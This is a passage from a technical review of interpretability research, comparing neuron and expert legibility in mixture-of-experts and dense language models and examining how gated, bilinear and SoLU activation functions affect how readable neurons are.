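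inneratom-ai examined this effect in two MoE models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for putting similar items together, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in these models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

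### Differences between neurons in the same expert

Sorting by the router can't explain everything, because neurons within the same expert also differ from one another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores the neurons of six MoE models by how much each adds to the residual stream on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. The score multiplies a neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight and by the length of the vector the neuron adds. The paper then lists the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each domain.

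Lists from two samples of the same domain shared 58–74% of their neurons, and lists from different domains shared 15–24%. Random lists would share about 6%. Part of the difference comes from routing, since texts from one domain tend to use the same experts. To remove the effect of routing, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much two lists would overlap if each expert kept its number of neurons on each list but those neurons were chosen at random. For example, if an expert has 1,000 neurons and 100 of them are on each list, chance would give 10 matches. The real overlap exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model.

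A typical expert contains neurons that matter for different domains, and its neurons can be more specialized than the expert as a whole. This helps explain why studies of routing disagree about specialization. On average, 13–23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons unique to a given domain. The router favored those experts on text from that domain, but most of them also served other domains.

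The lists depend on the format of the text as well as its domain. Lists from multiple-choice and free-form text with similar content shared only 35% of their neurons on average. The study included no dense models, so it can't show that being inside experts makes neurons more specialized.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would compare an MoE model with two dense models, one with the same number of active weights and one with the same number of total weights, because no single dense model can match both. All three would use the same type of neuron and train on the same text until they predicted text equally well. Researchers would test them on the same tokens and count an expert neuron's activation as zero whenever the router doesn't choose its expert. They would also compare randomly chosen neurons, or at least choose from the same number of neurons in each model.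 To find out how much the router's sorting of tokens contributes, they could also sort the dense models' tokens into groups and probe each group separately.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Yang and colleagues' chess models had the same training data and the same number of active weights, but different numbers of neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a dense model with a sparse model that keeps only its largest activations (TopK), using models with matched loss and 100 randomly chosen neurons. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to judge whether the neuron would be active on 20 new examples. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and about 61% for the dense model, a relative difference of 43%. Guessing would give 50%. The sparse design doesn't depend on dividing neurons into experts, so some of the benefit attributed to experts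 might come from sparse activity alone, although ReLU didn't help in the dense chess model.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained small dense and MoE models with the same number of active weights on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from one list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. They counted a feature as exclusive to one model if its vector for the other model was less than 60% as long. By this measure, 910 features were exclusive to the MoE model, 3,226 to the dense model, and 18,940 were shared.

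The study concludes that the MoE model learned fewer but more specialized features. The counts show that it learned fewer, but it is doubtful that they were more specialized. The MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only features were active less often. A feature that is active on more tokens is usually broader. Many of the "shared" features also had output vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. Crosscoder features are not neurons, so the study cannot show which model has cleaner neurons.

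### How many neurons a token needs

We can also compare the two kinds of model by counting the neurons each needs per token. If a model depends on only a few, a person has fewer to read, whether or not each neuron is clean.

Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the rest to zero. The experts the router chooses for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the strongest 320, or 7.8%, raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0, this would increase perplexity by about 6%.

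This count leaves out the model's shared expert, whose neurons all stayed on. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. That figure implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons and that the model keeps roughly 820 of 4,600 per layer. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

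inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense and six MoE. In each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
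| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose from the smaller to the larger of two Granite MoE models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

The 12% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model. 12% of 4,600 is about 550 neurons per layer, while the 7-billion-weight OLMo model needs about 3,300 in each of its 32 layers. On these figures, explaining a single prediction would require examining far fewer neurons in the MoE model. It would also require explaining why the router chose those experts, since the router had already excluded most of the layer's neurons from the count.

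The whole difference can't be credited to experts, because these models come from different developers and differ in training, size and age. The 2.9% limit is also stricter for models with lower losses. It allows a loss of 3.0 to increase by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 by only 0.058. Larger models usually have lower losses, so part of the rise in the table may come from a stricter limit.

The follow-up deserves some weight, but not much. It is a pseudonymous author's first post on the forum LessWrong and has no comments, so there is little sign that anyone else has checked it. But it applies a simple published method to many more models than Tigges and colleagues did, and its correction for the shared expert is hard to dispute.

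These counts may also indicate how easy the neurons are to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are easiest to describe when strongly active, and that they have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which together cover about 6% of activations. A model that needs 12% of its active neurons per token must also rely on some weaker activations, and one that needs 20–40% must rely on many more. If dense neurons follow the same pattern, a larger part of a dense model's computation would fall in the range where descriptions work poorly. That would be an advantage for MoE models, but the evidence that strong activations are easier to describe comes from a single MoE model.

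## Can an expert's job be put into words?

OLMoE has 1,024 experts, which together contain about 1.05 million neurons. If one short description per expert were enough, a person would have about a thousandth as many units to read, and nobody would need to train an SAE. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether this works. Herbst and colleagues found that a label of a few words fits most experts. Lasy and colleagues found that the router sends experts largely unrelated inputs that no single theme covers. Both studies included OLMoE, so different models alone can't explain the disagreement.

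### Labels from an expert's strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues had a reason to expect whole experts to be legible. If each neuron in an expert responds to few concepts, and the router sends the expert a related set of tokens, then the expert's combined output should serve one purpose. To find that purpose, they looked for the tokens on which each expert adds the longest vector to the residual stream:

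strength = g × ‖E(x)‖

Here g is the routing weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output for token x. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10 has a strength of 3, while one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 2 has a strength of 1.2.

They ran each model on two million tokens of varied text, split into passages of 32 tokens. For each expert, they ranked the passages by their strongest token and kept the top 40. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output promoted most, and it wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. In a separate step, the same model judged whether the label fitted the highlighted tokens in 20 other passages. Ten came from the expert's own top 40, and ten from the top passages of other experts in the same layer.

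Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Some labels are very specific. One expert handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and another handles the endings of chemical names.

The labels that failed were mostly too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes many kinds of verb after words such as "can" and "to". A few of its passages involved verbs like "defeat" and "prevail", so the label mentioned only verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer rejected nearly all the passages with ordinary verbs, so recall was 0.1. Precision was 1 and F1 was 0.18.

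A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right, either. One label, for names and places from non-Western cultures, scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely, they concluded that it responds to fragments of spelling, such as "iy" and "awa", rather than meaning. One of the passages it responded to most strongly was about the website GuruFocus. The label scored well because these fragments are common in Asian and African names, but it would mislead someone trying to predict what the expert does with other words.

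### The trigger-and-target test

A label should also predict what an expert does on new text. To test this, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence came with a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For an expert labelled as predicting the mechanics of role-playing games, one sentence was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", and the target was "mana".

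They picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and used 20 hand-checked sentences per expert, 600 in total. For each sentence, they ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. The labelled expert usually came first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router chose it 20% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight means little more than being chosen by the router. The 80% is also no better than chance, because an expert would go unused on 87.5% of tokens if the router used all experts equally.

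The router consistently chose the expert on that expert's own sentences, and the expert often ranked first. Since the sentences were new, these results are better evidence for the labels than the scores on passages from the same top 40. But the ranking measures only an expert's direct effect on the target word. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, although they didn't switch the expert off to see whether the model's prediction changed.

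### Tasks or narrow subjects?

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts are fine-grained task specialists. For example, an expert may operate mostly on LaTeX, but its specific job is to close brackets.

They also tested this claim without labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into groups of similar words, using anything from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared each expert's mix of groups with the average for its layer. Their score is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common, after a correction for chance differences. They calculated it separately for the tokens an expert receives and the words it promotes. Here are the scores for two OLMoE experts:

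| Expert | Received, 10 groups | Received, 5,000 groups | Promoted, 10 groups | Promoted, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted words were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialize in tasks rather than subjects. But splitting each group into smaller ones can never lower this kind of score, so some increase is unavoidable. The role-playing expert, whose speciality is a subject, also shows the same pattern as the bracket expert. The scores show that these experts promote narrow sets of words, which could reflect either a narrow task or a narrow subject.

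The scores for received tokens are a bigger problem for the labels, because both experts receive a nearly ordinary mix of tokens. Most of the tokens sent to the role-playing expert are common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a person who knew only its label could not predict most of what it processes.

### The superposed specialization hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must cover several fine-grained topics, which they call micro-domains, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. An expert's micro-domains could be related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are, which they call the domain specialization hypothesis. They instead propose the superposed specialization hypothesis, that an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated. For example, one expert they studied is active on both C preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

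Even a simple router can produce such combinations. It scores an expert by comparing the token's vector with a single direction, and two unrelated features can both point partly along that direction. Suppose an expert needs a score above 1.5 to be chosen. If a feature for bruises and a feature for diodes each add 2 to the score, either is enough by itself.

They give two reasons why training would favour these combinations. One is that the combinations limit interference. Bruises and diodes rarely come up together, so they can share an expert more safely than bruises and other injuries can. This extends Elhage and colleagues' explanation of polysemantic neurons to whole experts. It also means routing could make individual features cleaner while making the experts harder to describe. But related topics tend to have similar hidden states, and a linear router gives similar states similar scores,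 which favours sending related topics to the same expert.

The other reason is load balancing. Qiu and colleagues showed that balancing the load over only a few passages at a time splits each subject among many experts. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, so this reason applies to OLMoE only if the load was balanced over much smaller portions of each batch.

Load balancing also explains only half of the hypothesis, why one subject is spread over many experts. It doesn't explain why the pieces within an expert are unrelated. An expert that processed the verbs from every subject would satisfy the balancing penalty and still have a job that can be described in one sentence.

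### Counting an expert's themes

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to find the features that best predict when the router will choose each expert. They first calculated the expert's margin, its router score minus the score it has to beat. If an expert scores 2.0 and needs to beat 1.5, the margin is 0.5. They then estimated how much each active feature adds to the margin. If a feature adds 1.2, removing it would lower the margin to −0.7, and the router would choose a different expert. The best features for an expert are those that add much more to its margin on tokens where the router chooses it than on other tokens.

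They took the 20 best features for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single theme, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from equal-sized clusters would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6 clusters, on average. The experts' features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured in one late layer.

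This rules out only a very strict version of the opposing view, in which all of an expert's features belong to one narrow theme. With 50 clusters, even related topics like anatomy and diseases could be in different ones. The count also doesn't show how the features are distributed among clusters. An expert with ten features in one cluster and one in each of ten others would occupy 11 clusters, although half of its features shared a theme.

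Lasy and colleagues may also have raised the count by assigning each feature to at most one expert, even though these models use four or eight experts per token. If several experts relied on the same medical features, each would keep only some of them, and less related features would fill the remaining places. On the other hand, real clusters are rarely equal in size, and unequal clusters would bring the chance value below 16.6, so experts may be closer to random collections of features than the comparison suggests.

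They also found that predicting the router's choices requires many features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier limited to one active feature per token had a macro-F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.79 for one that could use 128. This fits the hypothesis, but a single broad theme could also involve many features.

### RouterInterp

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on this hypothesis, describes an expert as a list of situations. It takes the 45 best features for the expert and, for each one, collects passages in which the feature is active, some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the two sets and writes one description covering all the situations it finds.

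The description of a randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b mentions bruises and other injuries, technical writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. Injuries and electronic components are specific enough to predict from. "Technical writing" is much less useful, because here it includes code, mathematics, law and medicine.

To score the descriptions, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read 100 passages per expert. The router had sent the expert at least one highlighted token from 15 of these passages and no tokens from the other 85. Lasy and colleagues also tested labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method, and lists of the 100 tokens that the router most often sent to each expert. The table gives the mean F1 scores.

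| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token lists | 0.30 | 0.34 |

RouterInterp scored highest in every layer tested. On gpt-oss-20b, its score is about 65% higher than that of the token lists; an earlier abstract by Lasy and colleagues reported 57%. Only part of its lead over Herbst and colleagues' labels comes from using SAE features. When the explainer was given ordinary passages and no length limit, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

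The descriptions are still far from reliable. On gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. With those values, a reader would correctly mark about 10 of the 15 passages that used the expert and wrongly mark about 11 of the other 85.

Some of the errors may come from the scoring model's judgement. In a small check on 150 passages, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time about whether a description fitted, and people agreed with the model 86% of the time. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but the descriptions were loose enough that people could disagree about what fitted them.

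RouterInterp also gives up one of the main attractions of reading whole experts, since it requires an SAE for every layer it explains.

### Why 0.8 and 0.49 are not far apart

Herbst and colleagues' F1 scores are much higher than RouterInterp's, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the tests had different shares of positive passages. Marking every passage positive would score 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where half were positive, and 0.26 in Lasy and colleagues' test of RouterInterp, where 15% were.

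The effect on a competent scorer depends on the kind of mistakes it makes:

| Scorer | F1 with 10 positives, 10 negatives | F1 with 15 positives, 85 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every passage | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Judges 80% of each kind correctly | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Finds two-thirds of positives and marks no negatives | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the scorer is equally good in both tests. It wrongly marks 20% of the negatives in each, which is 2 passages in one test and 17 in the other. If RouterInterp kept its error rates but was tested on ten positives and ten negatives, its F1 on gpt-oss-20b would be about 0.7, much closer to Herbst and colleagues' 0.8.

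The mix of examples can't be the full explanation, because Herbst and colleagues' method also did worse than RouterInterp on the same test. On OLMoE, it scored only slightly above 0.26, the score for marking every passage. About 19% of its labels were so narrow that they scored zero, and the rest averaged about 0.38. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer, with instructions that false positives were a serious problem and that a matching word was not enough without a matching context.

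### What an expert does at its strongest and what the router sends it

The most important difference is in the passages used. Herbst and colleagues both wrote and tested their labels on the top 40 passages, which are the strongest 0.06% of the 62,500 passages (32 tokens each) in two million tokens. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of those tokens. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on passages where the router had chosen the expert, however weak its effect.

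The LaTeX expert shows how both studies can be partly right. Its label, about closing mathematical environments, scored a perfect 1.0, but Herbst and colleagues also report that the expert receives all kinds of tokens. The label describes well what the expert does when it has a large effect, but explains little about why the router chose it for a given token.

The seemingly unrelated inputs may also have something in common that SAE descriptions miss. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the router might group tokens that require the same operation, even if their meanings differ. An expert that closes brackets, for example, could be useful in many subjects. This suggestion would reconcile the two accounts, but it is untested, and it is hard to think of an operation that tokens about bruises and tokens about diodes would both require.

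A label for an expert's strongest cases covers most of what the expert does if its output is usually close to zero the rest of the time, but misses much of it if the expert also makes many small contributions.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what each expert contributes across 1.5 billion tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The output of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so an active SAE feature's activation can be divided exactly among the experts, apart from a constant. Suppose two experts have routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs would raise a feature by 5 and 2 before weighting. They contribute 0.6 × 5 = 3 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the first expert's share is 79%.

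These shares were much more concentrated than the routing weights. In layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.23, while the largest share averaged 0.51. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if its overall share is at least 20%. By that standard, 85–93% of the features in each layer had one or two dominant experts.

GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert in layer 30 dominates. For most experts, the descriptions centred on a few themes. One expert's features were mostly about Java and Android, another's were about front-end web code, and a third's were about geography and weather. This supports the view that experts have roles people can name, but not the claim that they are task specialists, because Java is a narrow subject rather than an operation like closing a bracket.

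The concentration may partly reflect the size of the SAEs, which have about a million features each. A very narrow feature is active only in similar contexts, and the router tends to choose the same experts for those contexts, so one expert may dominate the feature even if the experts have no overall themes. A label for a whole expert also leaves out a lot. In layer 30, the average expert dominates about 9,000 features, and Zhuo and colleagues summarized them with word clouds, which emphasize the most common themes and hide rare ones.

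Some of the disagreement may still come from differences between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, while gpt-oss-20b has 32 and OLMoE has 64, so each of Qwen's experts needs to cover fewer micro-domains. Lasy and colleagues accept that routing becomes easier to interpret when a model has far more experts, as Monet does.

An expert's role can also change during training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* proposes a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses SAE features to measure how semantically specialized experts are. Specialization did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text, so developers can't assume that a better model will have experts that are easier to label.

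## Does a gate make a neuron easier or harder to read?

A classic neuron compares the token's vector with one pattern. In most current language models, a neuron in an expert or a dense layer compares it with two patterns and multiplies the results. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the most common version, called SwiGLU. The second pattern might make a neuron easier to read by separating when it acts from what it does, but it might also make the neuron harder to read because a person has to understand both patterns and their product.

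### One neuron, four cases

The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the token's vector after rescaling, and w_gate and w_in are the neuron's two input patterns. Comparing x with w_gate gives the gate value, and comparing x with w_in gives the signal. The neuron then multiplies its output vector, w_out, by the activation and adds the result.

Swish(t) is t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). It is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The gate value and the signal can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

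| Gate value | Signal | Swish of gate value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.5 |

The same neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector, with the gate open or closed, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. If the four cases occur in different contexts, a full account of the neuron needs four descriptions. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but this estimate uses only two poles per neuron, each combining an open-gate case with a closed-gate case. Combining them matters less if one counts only strong activations, which tend to come from open gates.

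The word "gate" fits older designs better. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* traces gating back to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that processes a sequence one step at a time. An LSTM multiplies the values in its memory by gates between 0 and 1, so a gate can block a value or let it through but can't change its sign. The first gated feed-forward layers also used gates between 0 and 1, which leaves only two cases, one for each sign of the signal. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tried other functions in place of that gate, including Swish. Developers adopted the Swish version, SwiGLU, because models performed better with it, for reasons that are still poorly understood.

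### What a second pattern makes possible

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) offers the best case that gates make neurons easier to read. Suppose a neuron's gate responds when the next word should be a verb, while its signal and output both correspond to the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever the model already predicts about "review". At other times it does very little. A person could read the condition from the gate and the effect from the output.

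Gerstner and Schütze found that in many real neurons, the gate and the signal respond to the same concept in two different ways instead of having such separate roles. They call this double checking. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well", and its gate and signal both respond when "well" is already a likely next word. Its strongest activation in their sample was on "Oh", just before ", well".

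An example shows why it helps to have both the gate and the signal check for a concept. Suppose x has two entries, the concept lies along (1, 1), the gate pattern is (1, 0) and the signal pattern is (0, 1). The input (2, 2) gives an activation of about 3.5, while (2, 0) gives zero because the signal is zero. A ReLU neuron that read only the first entry would respond equally to both inputs. The gated neuron's strong positive activations require two conditions instead of one, so they should be easier to describe.

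However, the neuron is still active when the second condition fails. The input (2, −2) gives −3.5, so the neuron subtracts its output vector as strongly as it added it before. A ReLU neuron whose input weights point along (1, 1) would give zero for this input. The gate makes the positive case more specific, but it also adds a negative case to explain.

### Sorting neurons by their weights

Each gated neuron has three weight vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models by the cosine similarities between them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They counted two vectors as related if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors doesn't affect the class. The table gives their counts for OLMo-7B, with borderline variants included in the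 main classes.

| Class | Output vector and signal pattern | Output vector and gate pattern | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | related | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | related | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | related | 23,942 | 6.8% |
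| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The "review" neuron above would be a conditional enrichment neuron, since it strengthens what it reads only when the gate is open. In all 12 models, this class dominates the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of those neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

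Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that late neurons remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next word. This is plausible, but they had not yet tested it by switching neurons off.

The method takes less than a minute per model, needs no example texts, and classifies every neuron, whereas an earlier scheme based on outputs leaves more than 99% of OLMo-7B's neurons unclassified. Random vectors with this many dimensions would usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so a relation with a cosine of 0.5 must come from training.

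But a class describes only how a neuron's output relates to its inputs. More than 120,000 neurons in OLMo-7B share the label "conditional enrichment", and a person can't tell from the label which of them concern Ireland. Over half of the neurons are in the last class, which is defined by having no strong relation between inputs and output.

### Closed gates still do something

The class names also describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron with a signal of 2 and a gate value of 3 has an activation of 5.7, so it strengthens the direction it reads. If the gate value is −1, the activation is −0.5 and the neuron weakens that direction. A neuron whose gate is nearly always closed would therefore usually do the opposite of what its class name describes.

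In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found a layer where this happens on a large scale. Judging by the weights alone, only about one neuron in 200 in the first layer of OLMo-1B writes against the direction it reads. When they took the gate's behaviour on real inputs into account, about 199 in 200 did. In GPT-2 small, which has no gates, the two methods gave similar shares of such neurons at every depth.

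The early layers of gated models may therefore do less enrichment than they appear to, at least on average. A neuron's gate could still open on rare occasions and give the neuron a large effect in the opposite direction from its average, and its class name would then be right.

Neurons without gates can also have slightly negative activations if they use Swish or GELU, but never below −0.28. A gated neuron multiplies the small negative number by the signal. Swish turns a gate value of −1 into about −0.27, so a signal of 20 would give an activation of −5.4, about as large as the open-gate cases in the first table.

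These small contributions add up across a layer. Researchers had noticed that adjacent layers of a language model partly cancel each other's updates to the residual stream. One hypothesis was that a layer adds features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this by replacing a layer's update with a random vector of the same length. If the next layer were removing particular content, it should have opposed the random vector much less than the real update. But in the nine models that showed any cancellation, it opposed the real update only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as the random vector.

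Neurons with closed gates produced most of this opposition, accounting for 71% to 140% of it across ten gated models. The figure can exceed 100% because neurons with open gates may push the other way. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed-gate values to zero in a single feed-forward layer, the cancellation almost or entirely disappeared. Someone interpreting the network could easily mistake one layer's opposition to another for a correction, when it is mostly a side effect of the shape of Swish.

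It would be convenient if closed gates could simply be ignored, but some of them matter to what the model predicts. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, built a tool that collects example texts for each of the four sign cases separately. Their main example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output promotes "again", while its gate and signal both respond to the opposite of "again":

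| Gate | Signal | What the examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | "Again" is often the right next word, as after "once" |

The last case, where the gate is closed, is the clearest. When "again" is already a likely next word, the gate value and the signal are both negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron makes "again" even more likely. These activations are much smaller than the strongest ones, so a tool that collected only the strongest examples would miss them. This neuron is an exception to the pattern Tigges and colleagues found, because its weak activations are the easiest to describe.

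Gerstner and Schütze picked the neuron from a group they expected to be interpretable, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But there is other evidence that negative values carry information. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied a small class of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. Those that feed directly into a smooth function such as Swish often separate similar inputs by how far below zero the pre-activation falls, and many of these inputs involve syntactic tokens.

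### Leaving out the Swish function

A person who knows only the signal pattern can't tell whether a gated neuron will add its output, subtract it or do almost nothing. The gate pattern alone doesn't settle this either. Bilinear layers keep the product but make it much easier to analyse, by leaving out Swish:

activation = (w · x) × (v · x)

Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) then showed how to interpret them from their weights.

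Suppose x has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation is x₁x₂, which depends on the two entries together. But the product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the input (3, 2), this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, as it should. The neuron's output is now the input's match with the pattern (1, 1) minus its match with (1, −1), and a person can study each pattern separately.

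The same method works for a whole layer. To explain one output, such as the score for the digit 5, one adds up the products from all the neurons, weighted by their effect on that output, and rewrites the sum as

output = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each vᵢ is a pattern (an eigenvector), and λᵢ measures how strongly it raises or lowers the output. The formula is exact, and the patterns don't interact. No such formula exists for SwiGLU, because the effect of one pair of entries on a Swish gate depends on all the other entries.

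Pearce and colleagues tried this on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 patterns per digit had much weight, and dropping all but a handful barely changed accuracy. The main patterns were interpretable. For the digit 5, the top two detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Separate training runs produced similar patterns, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top ones. Squaring complicates interpretation because it makes a pattern respond equally to an image and to its negative.

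They also used a puzzle with a known answer, from an interpretability challenge in which people had to work out how a classifier labelled images. The hidden rule depended on how similar each image was to a particular picture of a 1, or to its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the original images, a hint and several clever steps. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and read the rule from a single dominant pattern in its weights. They couldn't have done this with the original model, because it wasn't bilinear.

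Bilinear layers performed almost as well as SwiGLU, reaching the same loss for the same training time and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Their readability still depends on how they are trained. Pearce and colleagues and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) both found that adding noise during training made the patterns easier to interpret.

The evidence for language models is much more limited. In a small model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". But they took the layer's input and output features from SAEs, so the weights showed how the features were connected but not what they represented. Anyone can view a pattern over pixels as a picture, but a pattern over the residual stream is a list of numbers that a person still has to interpret.

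### The softmax linear unit

An older experiment changed the activation function specifically to make neurons more legible. GELU is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron in effect acts as its own gate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over many neurons, which makes each neuron's gate depend on how its value compares with the others:

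SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The gate leaves layer values of (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than a feature with one neuron to itself, so training should favour giving features their own neurons.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64. Raters looked at about 20 passages for each of 660 neurons, for one or two minutes per neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

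In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gain in the smaller models is convincing because it appeared at four different sizes.

SoLU by itself made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalization step after SoLU, which brought the models to within about 5% of ordinary ones in effective size. But normalization enlarges small vectors, so if SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, normalization can restore it.

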